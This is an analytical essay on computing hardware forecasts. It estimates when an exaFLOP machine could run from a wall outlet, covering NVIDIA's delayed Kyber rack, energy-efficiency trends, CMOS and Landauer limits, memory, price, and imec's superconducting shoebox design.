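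### NVIDIA's Kyber rack

Kyber is the rack that NVIDIA designed for Rubin Ultra, the successor to its current Rubin processors. The first version, NVL576, was rated at 15 exaflops in FP4 and 5 in FP8 and would draw 600 kilowatts, according to *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026). At that efficiency, 25 trillion FP4 operations per joule, an FP4 exaflop still takes 40 kilowatts, about as much as 25 wall outlets can supply. NVIDIA later renamed the single rack NVL144, after its 144 processors, and in its 2026 roadmap planned to release it with Rubin Ultra in 2027, as Barchart's *Nvidia Says Kyber Is Still on Track* reports.

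On 6 July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The delay came from the midplane, a circuit board that has processor trays plugged into one side and networking trays into the other, and carries all the traffic between them. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the board is hard to make because it has 78 layers, pressed together from three 26-layer boards, with wires no more than 25 micrometres wide. Copper cables would avoid the problem, but the rack would need more than 20,000, adding over 30% to its weight and weakening the signals.

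SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had dropped a fallback plan to put two current racks back to back, after cloud companies disliked its awkward layout and the work of running it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, NVIDIA also cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four computing dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package) and kept the one with two, which delivers about half the performance. If the rack's rating also halves, to about 7.5 exaflops, Kyber will be roughly twice as fast as the current rack, mainly because it holds twice as many processors.

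NVIDIA disputed the report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that its "road map is intact" (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*). *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) describes this as a denial of the delay. The following week, Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Vera Rubin machines but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). It is too early to score this forecast because the deadline is still a year away.

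The Vera Rubin rack arrived in 2026 as planned. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that by November it was running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, after first shipments worth nearly $20 billion. Vera Rubin puts new processors into an existing type of rack, while Kyber needs a new rack, board and processors all at once.

NVIDIA has since promised another machine for 2027, Kyber Galaxy, which is a version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 for satellites. It shares little with the delayed rack except the name. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) gives its weight as about half a tonne and its size as about a third of the ground version's. If it matches the ground version's speed, it will be an unusually small exaFLOP machine in FP4, but it will have to shed just as much heat without surrounding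 air or water to absorb it.

### Which forecasts erred, and in which direction

The forecasts that were too optimistic each tied a speed to one unproven technology: stacked processors with water between them, Nervana's chips, layered transistors and possibly a 78-layer circuit board. Each had a sound physical argument behind it, but usually failed because of manufacturing, money or a competitor that improved faster than expected. imec's proposal for a shoebox-sized superconducting machine also depends on one unproven technology, which is a reason to doubt its dates more than its physics.

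The pessimistic error came from forecasting decades ahead and underestimating how much designers could change, including the number format. Horst Simon made a similar mistake about energy efficiency. Holding the number format fixed removes much of the pessimistic error, and may remove all of it for the desktop petaflop.

Forecasters were also better at predicting speeds than at predicting how engineers would reach them. Engineers built the petaflop rack without DARPA's new programming model, the desktop petaflop without electronic blood and the hundredfold faster training chip without Nervana. The failure of one design is therefore weak evidence about whether another will reach the same speed, and a forecast date that depends on a single design is much less reliable.

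These cases can't show how often hardware forecasts fail. People remember the forecast of a sugar-cube-sized supercomputer and forget a processor that shipped on time at the promised speed, so this list contains too many failures. Several entries were also goals rather than predictions. DARPA sets targets that it expects to miss fairly often, and Intel had a commercial interest in its forecasts. IBM's forecast for 2060 was made 47 years ahead, so it can turn out too pessimistic long before anyone can show that it was too optimistic.

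## How much further can silicon go?

An exaFLOP machine running on 1.5 kilowatts, roughly the limit of a wall outlet, would need hardware 48 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's newest in FP4 and about 420 times as efficient in FP16. In FP64, it would have to be about 10,500 times as efficient as the most efficient exascale supercomputer. If efficiency keeps doubling every two to three years, the FP4 machine becomes possible between 2038 and 2043. Silicon chips can probably reach the efficiency it needs eventually, but the chip industry's roadmap doesn't project that they will by 2037. The FP16 machine may be beyond silicon's limits, and the FP64 machine very probably is.

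### The distance to a wall outlet

For the AI formats, the best starting point is NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin processors, because the 100 megawatts cover more than the chips. NVIDIA rates the site at 1,400 exaflops in dense FP4 and 160 exaflops in FP16, which works out to 71 kilowatts per exaflop in FP4 and 625 in FP16. The site would peak at only 1.3 exaflops in FP64, so the German supercomputer JUPITER is a better starting point for that format.

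| Format | Hardware | Power per exaflop | Gain needed for 1.5 kilowatts | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | Rubin site | 71 kilowatts | 48 times | 5.6 |
| FP16 | Rubin site | 625 kilowatts | 420 times | 8.7 |
| FP64 | JUPITER | 15.8 megawatts | 10,500 times | 13.4 |

The last column converts the gain into doublings of operations per joule: 2^5.6 is about 48.

NVIDIA quotes peak speeds, so a program that reaches half the peak needs one more doubling. But a desk machine doesn't need a data centre's network or cooling plant. *AI energy use*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the processors' share of power in AI data centres at about 40%. If a desk machine saved all the rest, it would gain a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. The real saving would be smaller, because it would still need a power supply, a main processor and fans.

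### The dates

Multiplying the number of doublings by the time each one takes gives the wait. Counting from December 2026:

| Format | Doubling every 2 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2038 | 2040 | 2043 |
| FP16 | 2044 | 2048 | 2053 |
| FP64 | 2053 | 2060 | 2067 |

The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. A twofold error in today's efficiency, or a European socket with twice the power, moves any date by one doubling time, or two or three years. Adding one year to the doubling time delays the FP4 machine by 5.6 years and the FP64 machine by more than 13.

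### How fast efficiency is improving

Most historical estimates of the doubling time for energy efficiency fall between two and three years, but the fastest trends combine gains from better chips and shorter number formats. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects several earlier estimates. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and every 2.7 years after that. The efficiency of graphics processors in FP32 also doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years before 2023.

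The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that efficiency grew 34% a year, doubling every 2.4 years, and attributes almost all of the growth to more efficient chips.

The newest overview, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives two inconsistent rates for the growth in computation per watt. One is 40% a year, which means doubling every 2.1 years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years. Its example is closer to the slower rate. NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which means doubling every 2.5 years.

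Energy efficiency at a fixed number format has improved much more slowly in the latest chips. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 does 989 teraflops in dense FP16 on 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Rubin does 4,000 teraflops on 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on which reported power limit applies, or 1.7 to 2.2 trillion operations per joule. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in four years, and at that rate would take at least six years to double. Buyers who can switch to FP4, which the H100 doesn't support, get at least 15 trillion operations per joule from Rubin, about 11 times the H100's FP16 figure.

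Epoch AI finds that chips' FP16 speed has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, but newer chips also draw more power. According to its data, NVIDIA's 2016 P100 runs at 9.3 teraflops in FP32. Rubin reaches 130 teraflops in the same format, 14 times as fast. Comparing the P100's FP32 speed with Rubin's 35,000 teraflops in the less precise FP4 format makes the gain look 3,800-fold.

NVIDIA's William Dally, who had worked out the 2008 study's clean-sheet design, gave a similar account at a workshop in 2024. According to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), he estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024, a doubling every 14 months. At that pace, an FP4 exaflop would fit on a desk in 2033. But Dally attributed the gain mainly to shortening numbers from 32 bits to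 4, and said it hadn't come from smaller transistors. Extending the trend therefore assumes that designers can keep removing bits.

In FP64 there were no bits to remove. Atchley, Badia and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing*, give the power per exaflop for four successive machines at Oak Ridge:

| Year | Machine | Megawatts per exaflop | Doubling time since the previous machine |
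|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Jaguar | 3,000 | |
| 2012 | Titan | 330 | 0.9 years |
| 2018 | Summit | 65 | 2.6 years |
| 2022 | Frontier | 19 | 2.3 years |

The ninefold jump in 2012 came with the switch from ordinary processors to graphics processors, which a centre can make only once. The efficiency record across all listed supercomputers has barely moved in two years, from 72.7 billion operations per joule in the November 2024 TOP500 list to 73.28 billion for KAIROS, the current leader. Both machines use the same NVIDIA chip, and Tom's Hardware reports that the ten most efficient machines have kept their places since June. But two years of little change between chip generations are weak evidence about the next forty years, and a new chip built for FP64 could produce another jump.

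### Why voltage stopped helping

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Until about 2004, engineers also lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, a practice called Dennard scaling.

To fit twice as many transistors in the same area, engineers have to shrink each transistor's sides by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance then falls by the same factor. If voltage does too, the energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, falls by a factor of 1.4 × 2 = 2.8. The smaller transistors can also switch 1.4 times as fast. Heat per square centimetre stays the same, because 2 times the transistors × 1.4 times the speed ÷ 2.8 = 1, so chips got faster without running hotter.

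At a constant voltage, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. A chip with twice the transistors then gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square centimetre, even if its clock speed doesn't change. Designers have to improve the cooling, slow the clock or leave part of the chip idle.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors don't switch off completely. At room temperature, lowering the control voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current through a transistor by at most a factor of ten, however small the transistor is. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that chips need about 0.2 volts to keep this leakage acceptable, which allows a 2,000-fold difference in current. They need another 0.3 volts to drive enough current when the transistor is on, for a total of about 0.5 volts. Present chips run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.5 would halve the energy per switch,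 which is one of the 5.6 doublings in efficiency that the FP4 machine needs.

The industry's own roadmap implies even less. Its 2022 edition projects that by 2037 the spacing between transistors will shrink from 48 nanometres to 38 and the voltage will fall from 0.7 volts to 0.6, while the capacitance per unit length of wire will stay the same. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, the energy to charge them falls by a factor of (48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)^2, or about 1.7. Smaller transistors would therefore less than double energy efficiency in 15 years.

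The other gains have to come from design, such as circuits that switch fewer transistors per operation or move data over shorter distances. Atchley and colleagues expect most future speed gains to come from putting more silicon into each package, which also raises the package's power use and cost. They call the resulting gains per watt modest.

### Why shorter formats run out

Dally said that most of the gains from shorter number formats have already been made, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". An FP4 number can represent only eight magnitudes, a signed 2-bit number can represent two, and a 1-bit number can hold only a sign.

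The shared multipliers also take up proportionally more memory as the numbers get shorter. In NVIDIA's FP4, they add half a bit to each number, which is 12.5% extra at 4 bits but would be 25% at 2 bits and 50% at 1 bit. Chips have to add up the products in a wider format, and those adders don't shrink with the inputs. Even if neural networks worked well with single bits and each halving still doubled the efficiency, the two remaining halvings would cover only 2 of the 5.6 doublings. An exaflop reached this way would be in a 1-bit format, which is a lesser achievement than one in FP4.

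Dally hoped for more from sparsity. NVIDIA rates the Rubin site at 2 zettaflops with sparsity, or 50 kilowatts per exaflop. That is about 1.4 times as efficient as the dense figure, but only for programs with enough zeros in the right places.

He also said that next-generation technology would reach 100 trillion operations per joule, citing an experimental NVIDIA chip from 2022 that used 4-bit numbers and achieved between 17 and 95.6 trillion. At 100 trillion, an exaflop would take 10 kilowatts, about seven wall outlets' worth. If a complete computer could match that, efficiency would have to double less than three more times for it to run on one outlet. But an experimental chip doesn't have to feed a large model from memory, so its efficiency is a poor guide to how much power a whole machine would use.

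### Landauer's bound

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost entropy has to leave as heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that this heat is at least k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Landauer's limit is far too low to rule out a desk-sized exaFLOP machine. If an FP4 operation erased 30 bits at this minimum energy, an exaflop would take 0.09 watts. The Rubin site uses about 800,000 times as much.

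No practical chip could run that close to the bound, because heat makes electrons jiggle at random. The chance that this noise flips a bit is roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy barrier protecting the bit. With a barrier at Landauer's minimum, the chance is one half, so the bit would hold no information. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, a barrier of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors per second, while 60 kT would reduce them to one every three months. Reliable transistors therefore need a barrier almost 90 times Landauer's minimum.

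Ordinary chips also turn nearly all of this energy into heat, because they charge a transistor to store a 1 and drain the charge to ground to store a 0. Circuits that recover the charge could in principle use less energy, but they would require a different kind of chip.

### The ceiling for CMOS

CMOS is the silicon transistor technology of nearly all present chips. Ho and colleagues estimate its maximum efficiency at 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, which would let an exaFLOP machine run on about 210 watts. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

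energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage^2)

They give a range for each quantity because nobody knows how good the best possible chip would be. The middle values below are geometric means, which lie halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
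| Switches per FP4 operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 6.3 × 10^-11 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.245 |

The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch on a given tick, so the lower limit is 30. The upper limit assumes that control circuits and other overhead raise the transistor count tenfold, and that every transistor switches. The tenfold overhead matches the H100, which by their estimate has roughly 50,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it does per tick, while a bare multiplier would need only about 4,800.

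With the middle values, transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, which adds up to 107 watts for an exaflop. Ho and colleagues got their higher figure of about 210 watts by repeatedly drawing random values from all the ranges and averaging the results on a logarithmic scale. This average is higher because one unfavourable value can dominate the sum, while very efficient wires can't make up for wasteful transistors.

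The final model omits leakage. With an older transistor design, leakage alone would consume 520 watts in an H100-sized chip. Since the 2010s, chipmakers have used transistors shaped like fins, which leak so much less that the same calculation gives 0.01 watts. Leakage would matter again at very low voltages, because the circuit runs more slowly and leaks for longer during each operation. In circuits that other researchers analysed, energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts and rose below that.

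One standard deviation is a factor of 5 in either direction, so the ceiling corresponds to a range of about 40 watts to 1.1 kilowatts per exaflop. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, CMOS has an 89% chance of reaching an FP4 exaflop on 1.5 kilowatts and about a 1% chance of doing so on the 5 watts of a hand-held device.

Longer formats have a lower ceiling. How much lower depends on whether energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, or in direct proportion to it:

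| Format | Power per exaflop at the ceiling, square rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 0.21 kilowatts | 0.21 kilowatts |
| FP16 | 3.4 kilowatts | 0.85 kilowatts |
| FP64 | 54 kilowatts | 3.4 kilowatts |

Wang and colleagues' arithmetic unit uses 4.4 times as much energy in FP16 as in FP4, which is close to the proportional rule. Rubin is 8.75 times slower in FP16 than in FP4, about halfway between the two rules. An FP16 exaflop on a desk could therefore fall on either side of the limit. The FP64 machine is beyond the limit under both rules, so its forecast dates of 2053 to 2067 depend on a trend that would probably have ended by then.

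The model is also optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, leaves out memory, and in its best cases spaces transistors 2.5 nanometres apart. The wires alone would use 4.1 kilowatts for an FP4 exaflop, assuming the roadmap's wire length and voltage for 2037, present-day capacitance and 300 wires per operation. To stay within 1.5 kilowatts, designers could use only about 110 wires per operation, and no power would be left for the transistors or memory. This makes 2038 look early, even for FP4.

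Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2023) are more pessimistic. In their slides, they estimate that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from the ultimate limits on its low-level energy efficiency. A tenfold gain over the Rubin site would bring an FP4 exaflop down to 7 kilowatts, and designers would have to cut power another fivefold by using fewer switches and moving less data. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler circuits. But if Sandia is right about the transistors, the FP4 machine depends on design improvements that no roadmap guarantees.

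### Memory and heat

Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. The Rubin site can read 800 petabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, or one byte for every 1,750 FP4 operations. An exaFLOP machine with the same ratio would read 571 terabytes per second. At about 5 picojoules per bit, the figure Ho and colleagues give for current memory, reading at that rate would take 23 kilowatts, 15 times what a desk machine's power supply can deliver.

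Stacking memory on the processor would save power by shortening the distance data travels. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and if stacked memory could match that, the same traffic would take 2.7 kilowatts, which is still too much. If the designers allotted 500 watts to memory at today's energy per bit, the machine could read 12.5 terabytes per second, less than a single Rubin processor does now. Programs would have to perform 80,000 operations for every byte they read to keep the arithmetic units busy.

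Experts disagree about how much of AI's energy use goes to moving data. At the National Academies workshop, Vivienne Sze of MIT said that data movement dominates, while Dally said that most of the demand comes from computation because communication has become so efficient. They may have had different workloads or kinds of data movement in mind. In a desk machine with very efficient arithmetic, data movement would take a larger share of the energy, closer to what Sze described, because the energy per bit of memory traffic has been falling slowly.

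It is easy to remove 1.5 kilowatts of heat from a room, but harder from a small piece of silicon. An H100 gives off 86 watts per square centimetre. At that density, 1.5 kilowatts needs about 17 square centimetres of silicon, or two chips of the H100's size. An FP4 exaflop currently takes 29 Rubin processors. Each has two large dies, according to Lockwood, which makes about 57 dies in total.

Spreading the work over 57 dies would keep each one cool and save energy by allowing a lower voltage and a slower clock, but it would make the machine expensive. Fewer dies would cost less but run hotter. Stacking memory on the dies would create the same heat problem as IBM's sugar cube. Atchley and colleagues cite a forecast that stacked chips will more than double power density between 2021 and 2031, and expect that cooling may have to move to immersion or evaporating sprays.

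### Price

The computing speed a dollar buys has been improving faster than energy efficiency. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations, meaning operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so halving the number of bits counts as a gain only if the chip more than doubles its operations per second. The price per unit of speed barely fell until mid-2024, then dropped quickly as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips.

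At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. An FP4 exaflop is 4 × 10^18 bit-operations per second, so the chips for one cost about $2.9 million. Google's TPU v6e would lower this to about $1.1 million at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, but an outside buyer would probably pay more.

How soon this falls to the price of a desktop depends on the budget and on which trend continues. The 49% growth rate means doubling every 1.7 years, while Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 2.5 years for the longer trend since the early 2010s.

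| Budget for the chips | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2034 | 2038 |
| $10,000 | 2039 | 2046 |

A laboratory with $100,000 to spend could probably afford the chips before they were efficient enough to run from a wall outlet. With a budget of $10,000, the chips would become affordable and efficient enough at around the same time. These prices are for processors alone, and they assume that memory gets cheaper at the same rate. In late 2025, high-bandwidth memory was the most expensive part of an AI chip and perhaps the main limit on production.

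Electricity would be a small expense for such a machine. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 1.5 kilowatts all year costs about $1,300, compared with $63,000 for the 71 kilowatts that an FP4 exaflop takes today.

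## Could superconducting or other hardware get there sooner?

Superconducting or other hardware could possibly put an exaflop in a rack sooner, but probably not on a desk. The most explicit design for a small exaFLOP machine comes from imec, a Belgian chip research institute. It would perform 20 exaflops in a 16-bit format in a unit the size of a shoebox, but its refrigerator would be as large as three server racks and the system would draw 500 kilowatts. At 25 kilowatts per exaflop, it would be about 25 times as efficient as NVIDIA's newest hardware, but a single exaflop would still need 17 times the power a wall outlet can supply. imec has made and measured the basic parts, but the full computer exists only as a model.

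### The shoebox

Anna and Quentin Herr, then scientific directors at imec, published the idea in IEEE Spectrum in May 2024. In the article's opening, which Climateer Investing reprinted in *As The Amount Of Electricity Required By Data Centers Heads Toward Half* (2024), they claimed that their processor would be 100 times as energy-efficient as the best chips of the time.

The machine is a stack of 100 circuit boards. Its 20 exaflops are dense BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16 but fewer significant digits. imec also quotes 80 exaflops for the same machine in FP8 with sparsity. TechRadar's *Tech giant you've probably never heard of wants to put a data* gives the box's dimensions as 20 × 20 × 12 centimetres and calls the machine 20 times as fast as Frontier, but this compares the machine's BF16 speed with Frontier's FP64 speed. At 16-bit precision, the machine would match about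 70 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks.

The 500 kilowatts include cooling. The chips give off only 1 kilowatt, but they work at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), and imec assumes the refrigerator needs about 500 watts to remove each watt of heat.

imec also claims more than 100 trillion operations per joule. Dividing 20 exaflops by 500 kilowatts gives only 40 trillion, so the higher figure must refer to FP8 with sparsity.

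### How a junction computes

A superconductor has no electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The switch in a superconducting chip is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin layer of another material. A small current crosses this layer without any voltage. Above a critical current, the junction produces a voltage pulse that lasts about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and uses about 2 × 10^-20 joules.

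The pulse always has the same area, about 2 millivolts times 1 picosecond, because it moves exactly one flux quantum into or out of a superconducting ring. The flux quantum is a fixed amount of magnetic flux, and quantum physics allows the ring to hold only whole multiples of it. A ring holding one quantum can represent a 1, and an empty ring a 0. The current in the ring meets no resistance, so the ring keeps its bit without using power.

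The switches are less energy-efficient once cooling is included. At 500 watts of wall power per watt dissipated in the cold circuit, each pulse uses 10^-17 joules, about 60 times the middle estimate by Ho and colleagues for the best possible silicon transistor. Most of the advantage of superconducting logic comes from its wires, which carry pulses with almost no loss. Johnson (2026), in *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic*, compares a particularly low-energy kind of superconducting logic with 5-nanometre silicon. With cooling included, the superconducting logic uses about 100 times less energy for arithmetic and 1,000 times less for moving data.

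Low heat also makes stacking possible. Each board in the shoebox gives off 10 watts over 400 square centimetres, or 0.025 watts per square centimetre, compared with 86 for NVIDIA's H100. IBM's sugar cube needed water between its layers, but imec can stack logic chips directly on top of one another and fit a board into every 1.2 millimetres of height.

The 1-kilowatt estimate can be checked against imec's own component data:

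- 20 exaflops is 10^19 multiplications per second, each followed by an addition.
- A BF16 multiply-add unit has about 8,000 junctions, according to Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*.
- About 21% of the junctions switch in each clock cycle, at 2.87 × 10^-20 joules each. These figures come from Herr, Herr and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²*.
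- Multiplying these gives 482 watts. At that activity only 65% of the power reaches the junctions, which raises the total to 742 watts.

That leaves about 260 watts for on-chip memory, control circuits and links, so the estimate is tight but plausible.

### Why the refrigerator doesn't fit on a desk

The part of the shoebox needed for one BF16 exaflop gives off 50 watts of heat at 4 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would need (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts to remove each watt, or 3.7 kilowatts in total. No improvement in refrigeration could therefore let this design run at a BF16 exaflop from a wall outlet. If FP4 arithmetic gave off a quarter as much heat, an ideal refrigerator would need 0.9 kilowatts, but one with imec's assumed efficiency would need about 6 kilowatts.

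Small refrigerators are also much less efficient than large ones. The Herrs wrote that superconducting computers start to beat silicon at around 10 petaflops. At that speed, the superconducting chips would give off half a watt of heat, while H100s would draw 7 kilowatts. If the two break even there, a small refrigerator must use roughly 10,000 watts for each watt of heat it removes. At that rate, a refrigerator drawing 1.5 kilowatts could cool about 3 petaflops of BF16 hardware, hardly more than NVIDIA's DGX Station delivers at a desk in FP16.

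A rack-sized machine is more realistic. At imec's assumed efficiency, a one-exaflop machine would draw 25 kilowatts, well within what a single rack can handle. However, its refrigerator might need its own cabinet and would probably be less efficient than the large one.

### How much of the hundredfold advantage is left

If the shoebox were 100 times as efficient as silicon, silicon would need 2,500 kilowatts per 16-bit exaflop. NVIDIA's chips were already better than that in 2020:

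| Hardware | Kilowatts per 16-bit exaflop | Shoebox's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the hundredfold claim | 2,500 | 100 times |
| A100 processor, 2020 | 1,280 | 51 times |
| H100 processor, 2022 | 710 | 28 times |
| Rubin processor, 2026 | 450–575 | 18–23 times |
| Rubin site, with cooling and networking | 625 | 25 times |

Newer silicon has cut the superconducting design's advantage by somewhat more than half since the A100, but even against the A100 the advantage was smaller than claimed. *Superconducting Array of Arrays for Acceleration of Transformers* (Perumkunnil, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 trillion operations per joule as about 100 times better than conventional systems. That implies about 0.5 trillion for conventional systems, less than the A100's peak of 0.78 trillion. The imec researchers may have compared their design with silicon's measured speeds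 instead of its peaks.

imec now advertises a gain of up to 200 times. The Herrs' own start-up, Snowcap Compute, is more modest. In The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), the company puts its advantage in performance per watt at about 25 times after cooling, close to the lower rows of the table.

An AI company that can use FP4 has less reason to switch to superconducting hardware. The Rubin site needs 71 kilowatts per exaflop in that format, less than three times what the shoebox needs in BF16. A superconducting chip designed for FP4 would widen the gap again, but imec hasn't published figures for one.

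### Memory

Each bit of superconducting memory takes up 1.86 square micrometres by Kundu and colleagues' figures, about 90 times the area of a bit in the fast memory on a silicon chip. Most of the data therefore has to stay in ordinary memory chips, which their design places in a warmer zone at 77 kelvin. Each board has 2 terabytes of this memory and reaches it through 30,000 wires, so a hundred boards would need 3 million wires. The wires are partly made of copper, which also conducts heat into the cold zone.

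These links are too slow for the processors. A board of 64 processors can exchange 30 terabytes per second with its main memory, or 0.47 terabytes per second for each processor. An H100 can exchange 3.35 terabytes per second with its memory, although it is only 40% as fast at arithmetic as one of these processors. The board would have to do about 5,200 operations for every byte it moves to keep its processors busy, compared with 200 for the Rubin site at 16 bits.

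Kundu and colleagues modelled the performance of language models on one board and on 64 H100s. The board was 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast in training and 9 to 11 times as fast in inference. But these results assume a bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second per processor, 34 times the baseline. They argue that the links can be scaled up. In their test of a model with 405 billion parameters, a reply took 0.52 seconds at 32 terabytes per second and 8.8 seconds at 0.5, about 17 times as long. That slowdown is larger than the board's advantage over the H100s, so the board would probably be slower than the H100s with the baseline links.

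Memory capacity is also a problem. Kundu and colleagues note that serving 128 requests at once with the same model nearly fills the 5 terabytes of memory on 64 H100s. The same data wouldn't fit in the 2 terabytes on their own board.

Denser superconducting memory might help, but a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory called the mechanism behind existing types "fundamentally unstable" and warned that the problem could become critical in larger circuits. The laboratory is testing an alternative.

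### What imec has made and what it has modelled

Superconducting circuits have traditionally used niobium. imec uses niobium titanium nitride, which survives the heat of standard chip production and still works in much thinner wires. In December 2024, imec reported that its wires, junctions and capacitors met their target specifications (imec, 2024). In September 2026, it combined junctions and three layers of wiring in one circuit, according to *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm* (Adhimi, 2026). *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* (Electronics For You) also gives the size of the junctions.

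| | Made and measured | Modelled design |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest wire | 30 nanometres | 50 nanometres |
| Smallest junction | 150 nanometres | 210 nanometres |
| Layers of wiring | 3 | 16 |
| Junctions per square centimetre | 3.8 million | 400 million |
| Clock speed | 3 GHz, in an older circuit of 40,000 junctions | 30 GHz |
| Junctions on one chip | about 1 million, in an older niobium process | about 320 million in the multiply-add units |

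The individual parts are already smaller than the design requires, but the circuit is about 100 times less dense than the design calls for. The last figure in the table assumes 40,000 multiply-add units per chip. Kundu and colleagues write 400,000, but that many would not fit on the chip, and 40,000 units at 30 GHz give the 2.45 petaflops they report.

Nobody has built a superconducting processor close to this scale. Slides from SEMI (2021), a chip industry association, show a 16-bit processor with about 5,600 logic gates. Herr and colleagues mention a 4-bit processor that ran at 100 kHz, 300,000 times slower than the shoebox's planned clock speed.

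Larger circuits also have more places to trap stray magnetic fields. As a chip cools, tiny whirlpools of current can get stuck in its superconducting layers and disturb nearby junctions, and the pattern changes with each cooling. Herr and colleagues say this has historically been a dominant cause of failure. Their remedy is to cut small holes that attract the whirlpools. In 15 test coolings, every whirlpool that remained inside the test layer's edge ended up in a hole. This is encouraging, but the layer had no working circuits.

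### Funding and dates

imec's superconducting team has just over 25 people, according to Rouse (2026), in *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing*. Its funders include a Florida county, the US Department of Energy and the Army Research Office.

Snowcap raised $23 million in June 2025 and planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later. Great Sky, which combines superconducting circuits with light, raised $14 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Great Sky*. Together, the two sums are less than a fiftieth of what Intel paid for Habana Labs. SEEQC has used superconducting logic to control a five-qubit quantum computer, whose chips have to be kept cold anyway.

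Rouse's roadmap runs from 2025 to 2030. It begins with two or three layers of wiring, then moves to a process that outside designers can use, and ends with five to seven layers. The shoebox needs 16 layers, so imec doesn't plan to have the necessary chips by 2030, let alone the complete machine.

If junction density doubles every two years, as transistor density long did, it will reach 400 million per square centimetre in about 2040. Progress could be faster, because imec uses equipment that silicon factories mastered years ago, and Johnson expects about 100 million per square centimetre in a new process at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. But *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) describes the two largest industrial programmes to develop superconducting computers, both run by IBM. Neither produced a commercial machine. A date before 2035 would be surprising, and by 2040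 silicon may be close to delivering an FP4 exaflop in a desktop machine.

### Reversible, optical, in-memory and brain-inspired hardware

Four other approaches aim to save energy. The table shows the power each would need for 10^18 operations per second, calculated from a measured or rated result. The last column shows the power Rubin processors would need for the same rate with numbers of the same length.

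| Approach | Result | Kilowatts for 10^18 operations per second | Rubin |
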